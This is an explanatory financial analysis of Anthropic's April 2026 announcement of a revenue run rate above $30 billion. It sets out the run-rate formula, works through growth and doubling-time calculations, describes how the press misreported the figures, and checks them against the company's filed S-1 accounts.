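# Anthropic's $30 billion revenue run rate of April 2026: what it measured and how well it held up

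## What Anthropic announced on 6 April 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops Claude, a family of large language models (programs that read and write text and computer code). It sells access to Claude to businesses, software developers and individual subscribers. It had more than 300,000 business customers by September 2025, according to Anthropic (2025). Its closest rival is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

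On 6 April 2026, Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The company had been earning revenue for about three years.

The public had no way to check the number, because Anthropic was a private company with no duty to publish accounts. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Until then, outsiders had to rely on the company's statements and on what reporters could learn from people who had seen its accounts.

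### The text of the post

Anthropic published the $30 billion figure in a blog post about its expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom, a chip designer (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the post concerns computing capacity that Anthropic expected to start using in 2027. The post has six paragraphs, and the revenue and customer figures are all in the third, which is four sentences long.

Anthropic wrote that its run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, had "now surpassed $30 billion", up from "approximately $9 billion" at the end of 2025. It also said that more than 500 business customers were each spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis" when it announced its Series G, a private fundraising round, in February. By April the number exceeded 1,000, "doubling in less than two months".

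The February figure in that comparison matches Anthropic's (2026) announcement of 12 February, which put the number of million-dollar customers above 500. The same announcement gave a run rate of $14 billion, so the run rate also more than doubled in those 53 days. The April post omits the $14 billion figure and measures run-rate growth from December instead.

Nearly every number in the paragraph is a minimum, given with "surpassed", "over" or "exceeds", so the exact growth rate can't be calculated from them. A rise from 560 customers to 1,010 would clear both thresholds but would be an increase of 80%, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's statement that the number doubled. The million dollars is also an annualized rate of spending, so a customer that spent $84,000 in the latest month would count even if it had spent nothing in the previous eleven.

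Anthropic included the revenue figure in a post about chips to justify a very large purchase. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said the company was building the capacity it needed to serve "exponential growth" in its customer base, and that this was its largest compute commitment so far. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic habitually gave revenue figures in support of other news. The earlier $14 billion figure and the next one, $47 billion in May, both appeared in fundraising announcements. Anthropic gave no table or note on method with any of the three figures.

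### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic gave no measurement date, only the word "now". The date matters more than it would for most companies because Anthropic's run rate had risen from $14 billion to $30 billion in 53 days, an average of about $300 million a day. At that pace, moving the measurement by two weeks changes the figure by about $4 billion.

Anthropic also did not give a formula for the run rate. According to press reports, it is four weeks of usage-based sales times 13, plus a month of subscriptions times 12. The public learned of it first from The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information, a technology news site, and later from a line by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews that Willison (2026) reposted.

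The post does not break the run rate down by product or sales channel. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that Claude Code, its tool for programmers, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of the $14 billion. It gave no such figure in April, so readers could not tell how much of the additional $16 billion came from programming. Anthropic named the three big cloud platforms on which customers could buy Claude (those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft) but did not say how much they bought there, and this omission caused the most argument.

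The post did not mention costs or profit. It also gave no price for the chip agreement, its main subject. Varghese (2026) reported for Reuters the same day, in *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips*, that the financial terms were undisclosed. Readers learned that Anthropic was selling a great deal and had just made its biggest purchase ever, but they could not work out from this whether the business made money.

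Such limited disclosure was not unusual for a private company. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, written before the S-1 came out, attributed the shortage of information to private ownership. Still, Anthropic published very little alongside the $30 billion figure that a reader could test.

### The terms behind the figure

Suppose a business sells $1 million of goods in January, $2 million in February and $3 million in March. Its recognized revenue for the quarter, the amount it records under accounting rules, is $6 million. Its run rate at the end of March is $3 million times 12, or $36 million. The business has never taken in $36 million in a year. It will take in that much over the next twelve months if sales stay at the March level, sooner if they keep rising, and perhaps never if customers leave.

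Anthropic's own figures show the same gap. The company took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which drew on documents that Bloomberg had seen. A quarter of the $30 billion run rate is $7.5 billion. The imaginary business has a similar shortfall, with $6 million in revenue against $9 million for a quarter of its run rate. Fast growth produces a gap of roughly this size even when nobody exaggerates.

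News reports blurred the distinction between run rate and revenue almost at once. eNCA's *Anthropic partners with Broadcom and Google for AI chips* said the company was "on pace to bring in some $30 billion in revenue this year", which turned a rate from early April into a forecast for the calendar year. On 23 April, Axios' *AI+* (2026) dropped the qualifier and wrote that revenue had tripled to $30 billion. The eNCA version made Anthropic look smaller than it was. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* reported from the filing that the company recorded $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half alone. By August its run rate was above $65 billion.

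Anthropic sells Claude mainly through subscriptions, which have a fixed monthly fee, and through pay-per-use sales to businesses, which are priced per token. A token is the unit of text AI companies use for measurement and billing, about three-quarters of an English word. Pay-per-use sales, or consumption revenue, made up about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, Kahn found, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice.

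Billing by usage makes a run rate less reliable. A fixed subscription will probably bring in the same amount next month, but a usage bill depends on how much the customer uses. Willison cited an extreme case from an anonymous story in Axios, in which a company spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had forgotten to set limits for its employees. Multiplying that month's spending by 12 would add $6 billion to the run rate.

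**Compute** is the chips and data-center capacity that a company uses to train AI models and run them for customers. Companies describe large amounts of it in gigawatts, the electric power that the data centers can draw. Anthropic rents most of its compute from cloud companies. The April agreement covered about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom.

Businesses can buy Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a cut of each sale. Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and the platform's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). This is called gross reporting. Under net reporting, a company counts only the part it keeps or receives, which is how OpenAI treats some of its partner sales. The choice depends on whether the company is the principal, which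 controls the service before the sale, or an agent, which arranges the sale. Anthropic regards itself as the principal.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic and also sell its product, so money moves in both directions between them and Anthropic.

### The first week of coverage

On 6 April, many reporters treated the revenue figure as background. Varghese led with Broadcom's long-term agreement to develop chips for Google and first mentioned the $30 billion in the eighth paragraph. Others gave the revenue more prominence, and the Miami Herald's *Anthropic tops $30 billion run rate, seals deal with Broadcom* put it ahead of the chips.

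Some coverage made small errors about the customer count. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic taps Google and Broadcom for yet more AI chips* (2026) dated the 500 customers to the end of February, more than two weeks too late, which makes the doubling look faster than it was. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks deal with Google, Broadcom for TPU capacity* (2026) treated the 1,000 as all of Anthropic's business customers. The total was at least 300 times larger, going by the company's count from the previous September.

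By the following Monday, the post had led to four claims. They often appeared together, but evidence for one does little to support the others.

*The figure is sound.* Most outlets repeated it without question. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, accepted the number but wrote that annualized revenue was "not exactly what investors need to know", and that the sooner both companies went public and published proper accounts, the better. On 10 April, Albergotti (2026) warned in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* that revenue numbers in the press rarely match what companies later file. That warning was about leaks, but Anthropic had published this figure itself. The writer Ed Zitron was more sceptical still. In May, Willison answered such doubts by arguing that Anthropic had put its run rates in fundraising announcements, where lying to investors would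 be securities fraud, and that the real numbers would come out in the S-1 anyway. The fraud argument fits the $14 billion and $47 billion figures better than the $30 billion, which appeared in a chip announcement, but the S-1 argument applies to all three. It is a good reason to think the number was honest, though an honest run rate may still be a poor guide to a year's revenue.

The post does not mention OpenAI. The Information inferred that same week that Anthropic had passed OpenAI, after multiplying OpenAI's latest monthly revenue by 12 and getting $24 billion. If so, it happened earlier than the estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI had extrapolated both companies' growth and put the crossing around August 2026, with a range from February 2026 to April 2027. Albergotti disputed that Anthropic had passed OpenAI, because the two companies count cloud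 sales differently and counting OpenAI's sales Anthropic's way could add up to $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate.

A week after the post, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, claimed that no company had ever grown so fast. In Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*, he said he had looked for any company, in any industry or era, that had increased its revenue as quickly from a comparable size without relying on acquisitions, and had not found one. This is reasonable as a report of a search, but how much it shows depends on how thorough the search was. About two weeks later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 29 April, dropped that caution and stated as fact that Anthropic was the fastest-growing company in the history of American business.

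Within hours, investors expected the suppliers to gain, and Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in late trading. The rise cannot be credited to Anthropic alone, because Broadcom had announced its long-term agreement with Google on the same afternoon. The next day, The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) reported an estimate from analysts at the bank Mizuho that Broadcom would record $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026.

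A fifth issue, unrelated to revenue, soon became attached to the $30 billion figure. In the same article of 29 April, Axios listed Anthropic's growth alongside a fall in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly score out of 100 that researchers at Stanford and other universities give AI developers for how much they disclose. The average had dropped from 58 to 40 in a year. Axios complained that the public knows less and less about the models as they become more powerful, but it did not discuss the companies' accounts. Still, a reader who saw both facts on one list could easily conclude that AI companies were getting richer and more secretive together, and that the two trends were related.

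This report first examines the run-rate formula, because every later comparison depends on the choices made in it, and then the growth from $1 billion to $30 billion that the formula produces. Next come the accounts Anthropic filed in October, which give the most direct test of whether the figure was sound, and then who was paying and for what. These checks are needed before comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, or with Google and Standard Oil in their years of fastest growth. The report then covers the value of the Google and Broadcom agreement and the share of Anthropic's revenue that reached chip and cloud companies. The warning about disclosure comes last because it needs a different kind of evidence.

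## How to calculate a run rate

Anthropic's run rate is the last 28 days of pay-per-use sales multiplied by 13, plus one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12.

Willison (2026) quoted this formula on 31 May from a Reuters Breakingviews report that relied on an unnamed source. Anthropic has since confirmed the formula. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the S-1 of 26 October gave the same definition, though Anthropic left the figure itself for a later amendment. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the amendment, dated 10 November, put the run rate at about $81 billion as of 31 October.

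Anthropic probably calculated the $30 billion figure in April with the same formula as in its S-1. The S-1 definition covers only the October figure, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* gave the same formula when the run rate was $19 billion, and Reuters Breakingviews gave it when the run rate was $47 billion.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company made $2.0 billion in consumption sales over the last 28 days and collects $340 million a month in subscriptions. The consumption part of its run rate is $2.0 billion times 13, or $26 billion. The subscription part is $340 million times 12, or $4.08 billion. The total is $30.08 billion.

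These inputs are invented, and subscriptions probably made up a slightly larger share of Anthropic's actual revenue. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts subscriptions at 21% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026. At that share, a $30 billion run rate works out to about $1.82 billion in consumption sales over 28 days and $525 million in monthly subscription revenue.

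The multiplier is 13 because 28 days fit into a year 13 times, with one day left over. People used to monthly figures may multiply by 12 instead, which leaves out four weeks of sales and, in this example, lowers the run rate by $2 billion. The opposite mistake is to multiply sales for a 31-day month by 13, which counts 403 days of sales as a year. The table applies each method to the same company with the same daily sales.

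| Method | Calculation ($ billion) | Run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's formula | 2.0 × 13 + 0.34 × 12 | $30.08 billion |
| 28-day sales times 12, by mistake | 2.0 × 12 + 0.34 × 12 | $28.08 billion |
| 31-day sales times 13, by mistake | 2.21 × 13 + 0.34 × 12 | $32.87 billion |
| OpenAI's reported method | (2.0 + 0.313) × 13 | $30.07 billion |

The two mistaken results are almost $5 billion apart, although nothing about the business has changed.

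Using 28 days for consumption sales keeps the length of the month from affecting the run rate. A customer who uses Claude equally every day will pay 11% more in March than in February because March is longer. A 28-day window also contains four of each weekday, so every window has the same number of weekend days. Subscriptions don't need this treatment, since a subscriber pays the same fee in both months.

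OpenAI uses a simpler method, multiplying its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, a person with direct knowledge of its finances told The Information. Subscription revenue must also be converted to four weeks, so $340 million a month becomes about $313 million. The result is within about $10 million of Anthropic's, so the formulas hardly affect a comparison of the two companies. The comparison is difficult because Anthropic reports cloud sales gross while OpenAI reports some of them net.

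### When one month is unusual

A run rate based on a four-week window multiplies the revenue from that window by 13, which assumes that spending will continue at the same rate all year. That is reasonable for a customer that runs the same software on Claude every day, but not for one that ran up a large bill by mistake.

Willison (2026) passed on an Axios report of a customer that accidentally ran up a $500 million bill. If all the spending fell within one 28-day window, Anthropic's formula would add $6.5 billion to the run rate. The bill would add only $500 million to the year's sales, assuming the customer paid in full and then set spending limits.

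In the worked example, suppose this customer accounts for $500 million of the $2.0 billion in consumption sales. Without that $500 million, the run rate is $23.58 billion instead of $30.08 billion, so more than a fifth of the headline figure is due to an accident. Over the following four weeks, the spending drops out of the window and the run rate falls by $6.5 billion, even if every other customer's spending stays the same.

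There is no evidence that this bill affected the April figure. Axios published the story in late May and described the spending as recent. Its only source was an unnamed consultant talking about an unnamed client. The case still illustrates how much a single customer could change the run rate.

Unusually quiet periods lower the run rate. Anthropic warned in its filing that holidays can make it swing, Ehsan reported. If the company measured its $9 billion for the end of 2025 on 31 December, the window began on 4 December and included Christmas, when many offices close. The $9 billion would then be a little low, which would slightly overstate the growth that followed.

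### When sales are growing quickly

Growth causes a different error, making the run rate too low. The sales in a 28-day window are on average 14 days old, so the run rate describes the business as it was about two weeks earlier. This hardly matters for a company growing by 10% a year, but it mattered a great deal for Anthropic in March 2026 because its revenue was growing much faster.

To estimate the effect, start with two run rates and the number of days between them. Anthropic crossed $19 billion at the end of a month that must have been February, since it had reported $14 billion on the 12th of that month, and it announced more than $30 billion on 6 April, 37 days later. The calculation then has three steps:

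1. Divide 30 by 19, which gives growth of 58% over the 37 days.
2. Take the 37th root of 1.58 to get the daily rate, about 1.24%.
3. Compound that rate over the 14-day lag, which gives about 19%.

So if sales grew steadily, the pace on the last day of the window was about 19% higher than the average for the whole window. In the worked example, consumption sales would be running at about $30.9 billion a year on the final day, against the $26 billion in the formula. (Averaging over all 28 days, instead of using the midpoint, gives 18%.)

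This answer is uncertain because both run rates are thresholds that Anthropic had passed, and the company did not say in April when it took the measurement. If it took the measurement on 31 March, the same growth happened in 31 days and the lag comes to 23%.

The effect of a lag shrinks as growth slows. Ehsan calculated that the run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later. At that growth rate, a 14-day lag makes a difference of about 6%.

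It isn't safe to assume that a one-off burst and the window lag will roughly cancel out, even though in the example the burst adds $6.5 billion and the lag hides $4.9 billion. The burst disappears within weeks, but the growth hidden by the lag shows up in the next run rate if customers keep using the product at the new level.

The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* made the common criticism that companies like to lead with run rates because they flatter the latest and fastest month. A growing company's run rate does far exceed its sales over the past year, most of which was much slower. But because of the lag, the figure is already slightly out of date when it is announced, so it understates current sales.

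Anthropic wrote in its filing that the run rate is not a forecast, and warned that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, described the July figure to Morningstar as "a forward-looking projection", but Anthropic's description is better because the formula contains no assumption about new customers, cancellations or prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts alone lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra.

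### Run rate and annual recurring revenue

Some writers called the $30 billion "ARR". The anonymous *Private Company Research Note*, for example, lists it as Anthropic's ARR for April 2026 and defines the term as monthly revenue times 12. In the software industry, ARR normally stands for annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscription contracts in force on a given day. Some people also use it for "annualized run rate", which is probably how the confusion arose.

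Annual recurring revenue can be more secure than a run rate of the same size. A software company with 1,000 customers on one-year contracts at $12,000 each has $12 million of annual recurring revenue. If customers stop using the software in March, they still owe the rest of the year's fees. A company that charges by use may have the same $12 million run rate, but its sales stop as soon as its customers stop using the product.

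Most of Anthropic's sales are of the second kind. Customers of its API, the interface through which developers connect their software to Claude, pay for each token they use and have no minimum commitment, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. Some large businesses do sign fixed-rate contracts that commit them to paying for reserved capacity.

Many business customers pay both a fixed fee and a charge that varies with usage. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan started at $20 per seat per month, billed annually, with a minimum of 20 seats and a separate charge for usage, so the smallest customer on the plan is committed to $4,800 a year. If its employees also run up $84,000 of usage in a month, it counts as a customer spending more than $1 million a year, though over 99% of that spending is optional.

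Only the subscription revenue in the worked example, $4.08 billion of the $30.08 billion, could count as annual recurring revenue. Even that is a high estimate, since many subscribers pay monthly and can cancel.

Anthropic's accounts contain a better measure of what customers have promised to pay, called remaining performance obligations, which is the revenue the company has yet to recognize under signed contracts. Sacra reported that it was $10.8 billion on 30 June and $13.8 billion on 30 September. The September figure equals about ten weeks of sales at the $71 billion run rate Ehsan estimated for that date. Accounting rules let companies leave out some contracts of a year or less, so customers may have committed to more, but the total would have to be several times higher for the whole run rate to count as contracted.

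The risk in this arrangement was visible by early June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were starting to push back against the cost of AI, and suggested that Anthropic could be affected more than its rivals because it depends so heavily on business customers. It also described Anthropic as on track for nearly $50 billion in "annual revenue", which again made the run rate sound more settled than it was. The run rate kept rising through October even though customers were free to spend less. That is good evidence of demand, but customers could still cut their spending later.

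### Questions to ask of a run-rate claim

These questions apply to any company that announces a run rate, and most of them take one sentence to answer.

- On what date did the window end, and why did the company publish then? A private company can wait for a good month. In a period of fast growth, two run rates measured a few weeks apart are not comparable.
- How long was the window, and does the multiplier match it?
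- Did the company annualize revenue or bookings? Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some companies use recent bookings, meaning orders signed. The difference is large for annual plans. A business that pays $240 upfront for a year of Claude on one Team seat brings in $20 of revenue a month, which annualizes to $240. Multiplying the upfront payment by 12 gives $2,880.
- How much of the window came from the largest customer, and what is the run rate without it?
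- Will the company want to keep all of this revenue? Anthropic wrote that its run rate can include sales to customers whom it later finds to have broken its usage policies. It estimated that customers who broke those policies or its commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The same share of a $30 billion run rate is $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.
- Does the figure include the cut that cloud platforms keep?
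- If every customer stopped using the product tomorrow, how much would they still owe?
- Has anyone outside the company checked it? Nobody had independently verified Anthropic's run rate even when it appeared in the S-1, as the company itself acknowledged there. The closest substitute is to compare it with recognized revenue for the quarters before and after the announcement.

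## Measuring the growth from $1 billion to $30 billion

Anthropic's run rate doubled about every 115 days during 2025, then about every 55 days between 31 December 2025 and 6 April 2026. These estimates rely on a handful of run-rate figures for specific dates, some better sourced than others.

### The dated figures

Anthropic itself published the run rates of $9 billion, $14 billion and $30 billion. The $19 billion figure came from Dario Amodei, the company's co-founder and chief executive. *Anthropic is going to be just fine* (Heath, 2026) reports that Amodei told investors at a Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March that Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February alone, which took the total above $19 billion.

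The older figures are less well sourced. VentureBeat put the run rate at $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion by December 2024 but did not say where either number came from. InterCapital gave the same two numbers and credited Bloomberg, Anthropic and CNBC together, so it is unclear which source supplied which figure. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic hits $9B revenue run rate in 2025* (2026) put the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025.

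| Date | Run rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | about $87 million | VentureBeat, no source named |
| December 2024 | about $1 billion | VentureBeat, no source named |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | TBPN Digest |
| 31 December 2025 | about $9 billion | The company, on 6 April 2026 |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | The company, in its Series G announcement |
| End of February 2026 | over $19 billion | Amodei, to investors on 4 March |
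| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | The company, in the Google and Broadcom post |

Anthropic's February 2026 announcement supports the early press figures. The company said its run rate, then $14 billion, had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. That implies a run rate below $1.4 billion in February 2025 and below $140 million in February 2024, and the press figures are under both limits.

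The other check on the $87 million figure uses the filed accounts. Anthropic recorded $386 million of revenue in 2024, as the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. A run rate that grows exponentially at a steady rate from $87 million to $1 billion over a year averages about $374 million (the difference between the two figures divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio). That is within 4% of the recorded revenue, so the $87 million is probably about right, even though nobody has said who supplied it.

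Dates cause more trouble than amounts in measuring this growth. *Anthropic Revenue Hit 14 Billion Run Rate by February 2026* (Walker, 2026) gives a run rate of $100 million for January 2023, when Anthropic had no revenue. The company said in February 2026 that it had earned its first dollar less than three years earlier, and it recorded only $41 million in all of 2023. Walker almost certainly meant January 2024. Using the wrong date makes the run rate appear to take two years to grow from $100 million to $1 billion, which gives a doubling time of 220 days, about twice the true one.

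### How to get a growth rate from two figures

The calculation for the first months of 2026 goes like this:

1. Count the days between the two dates. From 31 December to 6 April is 96 days.
2. Divide the later run rate by the earlier one. $30 billion divided by $9 billion is 3.33.
3. Find how many doublings that is, by dividing the logarithm of 3.33 by the logarithm of 2. The answer is 1.74. As a rough check, two doublings would have taken $9 billion to $36 billion, so the answer should be a little under two.
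4. Divide the days by the doublings. 96 divided by 1.74 is about 55 days.

At the same pace, the run rate would be about 97 times larger after a year (3.33 raised to the power of 365/96).

A common mistake is to scale the percentage instead of compounding it, which understates the yearly rate by a factor of about ten. The run rate rose by 233% in 96 days, and multiplying 233% by 365/96 gives 887% a year, or roughly tenfold. A smaller mistake is to confuse a percentage increase with a multiple. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, correctly reported that first-half revenue was up 1,300% on a year earlier. That makes it 14 times as large, because the increase is added to the original amount.

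The next table shows the method's results for each period on record. The assumed dates are the middle of the month for the January 2024 and July 2025 figures and 31 December 2024 for the $1 billion figure.

| Period | Growth | Doubling time | Same pace for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | 11.5-fold | 100 days | 13-fold |
| January to mid-July 2025 | 4-fold | 98 days | 13-fold |
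| Mid-July to December 2025 | 2.25-fold | 144 days | 6-fold |
| All of 2025 | 9-fold | 115 days | 9-fold |
| 31 December 2025 to 6 April 2026 | 3.3-fold | 55 days | 97-fold |

Growth slowed in the second half of 2025, which the year's average of 115 days doesn't show. Epoch AI found the same slowdown using a different method. It fitted a curve to all the run rates it could collect since Anthropic first reported $1 billion, and estimated growth of about tenfold a year, with a range of 8 to 12. When it allowed the growth rate to change, the best fit put the change in July 2025, with growth of sevenfold a year afterwards. It called the evidence for this change weak, at odds of about seven to one.

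The quarterly accounts, published later, settle the matter. Parekh gives revenue for the first quarter of 2025. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives the second quarter's revenue, from investor documents, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third's. Fourth-quarter revenue was $2,040 million, which is the full-year total of $4,585 million minus $2,545 million for the first nine months, both listed by Sacra.

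| Quarter | Recognized revenue | Multiple of the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $376 million | |
| Second, 2025 | $787 million | 2.1 |
| Third, 2025 | $1,382 million | 1.8 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2,040 million | 1.5 |
| First, 2026 | $4,731 million | 2.3 |

Growth slowed in every quarter of 2025, so in January 2026 there was good reason to expect it to keep slowing, but it jumped instead. The jump also appears in revenue that Anthropic had already earned, so it can't be a quirk of the run-rate formula.

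### How much the dates matter

The 28-day window behind the $30 billion figure may have closed on 31 March, six days before the post. If so, the run rate took 90 days to grow from $9 billion, and its doubling time was 52 days rather than 55.

The starting figure is uncertain too. Heath reported that Amodei told an audience at Davos in January that the run rate had nearly reached $10 billion by the end of 2025. Growth from $10 billion to $30 billion over the same 96 days gives a doubling time of 61 days, so the plausible range is 52 to 61 days. For 2025, moving the date of the $1 billion figure by a month in either direction gives a doubling time of about 105 to 125 days. These ranges are far apart, so growth clearly sped up whichever dates are right.

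An error in the date affects the doubling time more when the interval is shorter. A one-week error changes the doubling time by 2% over a year, 7% over 96 days and 44% over 16 days.

The $14 billion run rate that Anthropic published on 12 February was probably about a week old, so measuring growth from that date overstates the pace. Anthropic wrote, "Today, our run-rate revenue is $14 billion", and the run rate reached $19 billion 16 days later, at the end of the month. Those figures imply a doubling every 36 days, by far the fastest pace in the series. But Amodei said the company added $6 billion in February, so it must have started the month at about $13 billion. If it grew at a steady percentage rate from there, the run rate passed $14 billion around 5 or 6 February and was about $15.3 billion on the 12th.

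It is safer to drop the 12 February figure and use month-end figures. The run rate then goes from $9 billion to $13 billion to $19 billion to $30 billion, with doubling times of 58, 51 and 56 days. The last doubling time is 47 days if the $30 billion figure was measured on 31 March. Growth was fairly even on these figures, and the apparent burst in late February disappears.

The two-week lag in each run rate does not affect the growth calculations as long as Anthropic measured every run rate the same way, because the number of days between measurements is unchanged.

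### Amodei's 80-fold growth

At Anthropic's developer conference in San Francisco on 6 May 2026, Amodei explained why the company was short of computing capacity. According to VentureBeat, Amodei said it had planned for tenfold annual growth, "and yet we saw 80x".

The 80-fold figure is an annualized rate for the first quarter. If revenue and usage had kept growing for a full year as they did from January to March, they would have ended up 80 times larger. A year has four quarters, so revenue and usage grew by the fourth root of 80, or 2.99, which means they roughly tripled during the quarter.

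Some reports left out the word "annualized". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, used the word in the first sentence but not in the headline. InterCapital wrote that the business grew 80-fold "in the first quarter alone". That is impossible, because a company that reached $30 billion after growing 80-fold in three months would have started the year at $375 million, and Anthropic started it at about $9 billion. The Fortune article itself described the $30 billion as a threefold increase on the previous year.

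Amodei's number fits the run rates only loosely. Growing from $10 billion to $30 billion in a quarter is a tripling, which annualizes to 81-fold growth (three to the fourth power). Starting from $9 billion gives 123-fold. Annualizing raises any error in the quarterly figure to the fourth power, so a difference of about 10% in the December run rate changes the result by half. Anyone quoting an annualized quarterly rate should also give the growth for the quarter.

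Recognized revenue gives two lower growth figures for the same quarter. The $4.73 billion that Anthropic recorded was 12.6 times the $376 million of a year earlier. It was also 2.3 times the revenue of the previous quarter, a rate that would compound to about 29-fold growth in a year. (Some calculations give 12.7 instead of 12.6 because, before the S-1 gave quarterly figures, the year-earlier quarter could only be estimated by subtracting $787 million from a rounded first-half total of $1.16 billion, which leaves $373 million.)

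Growth rates of 80-fold, 29-fold and 12.6-fold are all defensible for the first quarter of 2026. The 80-fold rate compares the end of the quarter with its beginning. The 29-fold rate compares the quarter's average with the previous quarter's, so it includes the slower growth of late 2025. The 12.6-fold rate covers a full year, including most of the 2025 slowdown. Amodei was talking about chips, and the 80-fold rate is the most useful for deciding how many to rent, because a company has to serve the customers it has at the end of March, not the average for the quarter. The 12.6-fold rate is better for judging how fast the business has grown, because it measures growth over an actual year.

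None of the three is a forecast. Eighty-fold growth over all of 2026 would have meant a run rate of $720 billion by December, but Sacra put it at about $80 billion at the end of October.

### What Anthropic had expected

Amodei had planned for tenfold growth a year, which would have multiplied the run rate by 1.78 in one quarter, from $9 billion to $16 billion. VentureBeat wrote in a chart caption that the actual pace had outstripped the company's forecasts "by a factor of eight", but that is the ratio between two yearly growth rates, 80-fold and tenfold. Anthropic's run rate had tripled by the end of March, which put it about 70% ahead of plan, far less than eightfold. That is still a large forecasting error for a company that has to arrange its data centers well in advance.

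Anthropic seems to have given investors a lower forecast. Epoch AI, citing press reports about what the company told investors, wrote that Anthropic was projecting growth of fourfold or less in 2026. Epoch AI did not say whether this meant the run rate or revenue for the year, but the forecast was far too low either way. Fourfold growth in the run rate would have brought it to at most $36 billion by the end of December, and Anthropic had covered more than three-quarters of that increase by 6 April. If the forecast was for recognized revenue, it was at most $18.3 billion for the year, and Anthropic brought in $16.3 billion in the first half alone.

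Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic IPO* gives a more specific target, a run rate between $20 billion and $26 billion at the end of 2026. The site's own fact-check did not find these numbers in the article it cited, so they deserve little weight. The range is 2.2 to 2.9 times the December figure, which is consistent with fourfold or less. If the target was real, Anthropic passed the top of the range in late March, nine months early.

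The tenfold plan and the fourfold projection are hard to reconcile, but they may have served different purposes. A company has good reason to give investors a number it is confident of beating, and to arrange capacity for something closer to its best case, because it loses sales when capacity runs out. Amodei may also have been describing a general rule rather than the 2026 budget. According to TBPN Digest, he had publicly expected tenfold growth in 2025 as well, and the company fell short. The shortfall was small, since the run rate grew ninefold that year by the company's figure and nearly tenfold by Amodei's.

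Outside forecasts based on past growth were no more accurate than the company's. Extending Epoch AI's trend of tenfold annual growth from $9 billion on 31 December gives $16.5 billion for 6 April, a little over half of what Anthropic announced. Epoch's later, slower trend gives $15 billion.

Amodei was more optimistic about the competition with OpenAI. In an interview for a December 2025 cover story, he said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year (Fortune, 2026). The Information estimated that this had happened by April 2026, but its estimate is disputed.

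The growth figures may understate demand, because a run rate counts only what a company sells and Anthropic was short of capacity. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude Code users had complained for months about tightening usage limits, and on the day of Amodei's talk Anthropic announced that it would rent an entire data center from SpaceX and raise those limits. If customers wanted more of Claude than Anthropic could supply in the spring of 2026, demand was doubling even faster than once every 55 days, though no published figures show how much faster.

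## Checking the figure against filed accounts

Anthropic's run rates imply total sales of about $4.8 billion for January to March 2026, close to the $4.73 billion of revenue in its filed accounts.

The S-1 covered the period to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. Rijo used these documents for revenue of $16,286 million in the first half and $11,555 million in the second quarter, which leaves $4,731 million for the first quarter.

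### Adding up the first quarter

Dividing a run rate by 365 gives one day's sales, so the check requires a run rate for every day of the quarter. Only four are available: $9 billion on 31 December, $14 billion on 12 February, $19 billion on 28 February and $30 billion on 6 April. The simplest way to fill the gaps is to assume sales grew by a constant percentage each day between one figure and the next.

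1. Start with the first pair, $9 billion and $14 billion, which are 43 days apart.
2. Find the average run rate between them by dividing the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio. $5 billion divided by 0.442 is $11.3 billion.
3. Multiply by 43/365 to get sales for those days, $1.33 billion.
4. Do the same for 13 to 28 February. The average is $16.4 billion over 16 days, or $0.72 billion of sales.
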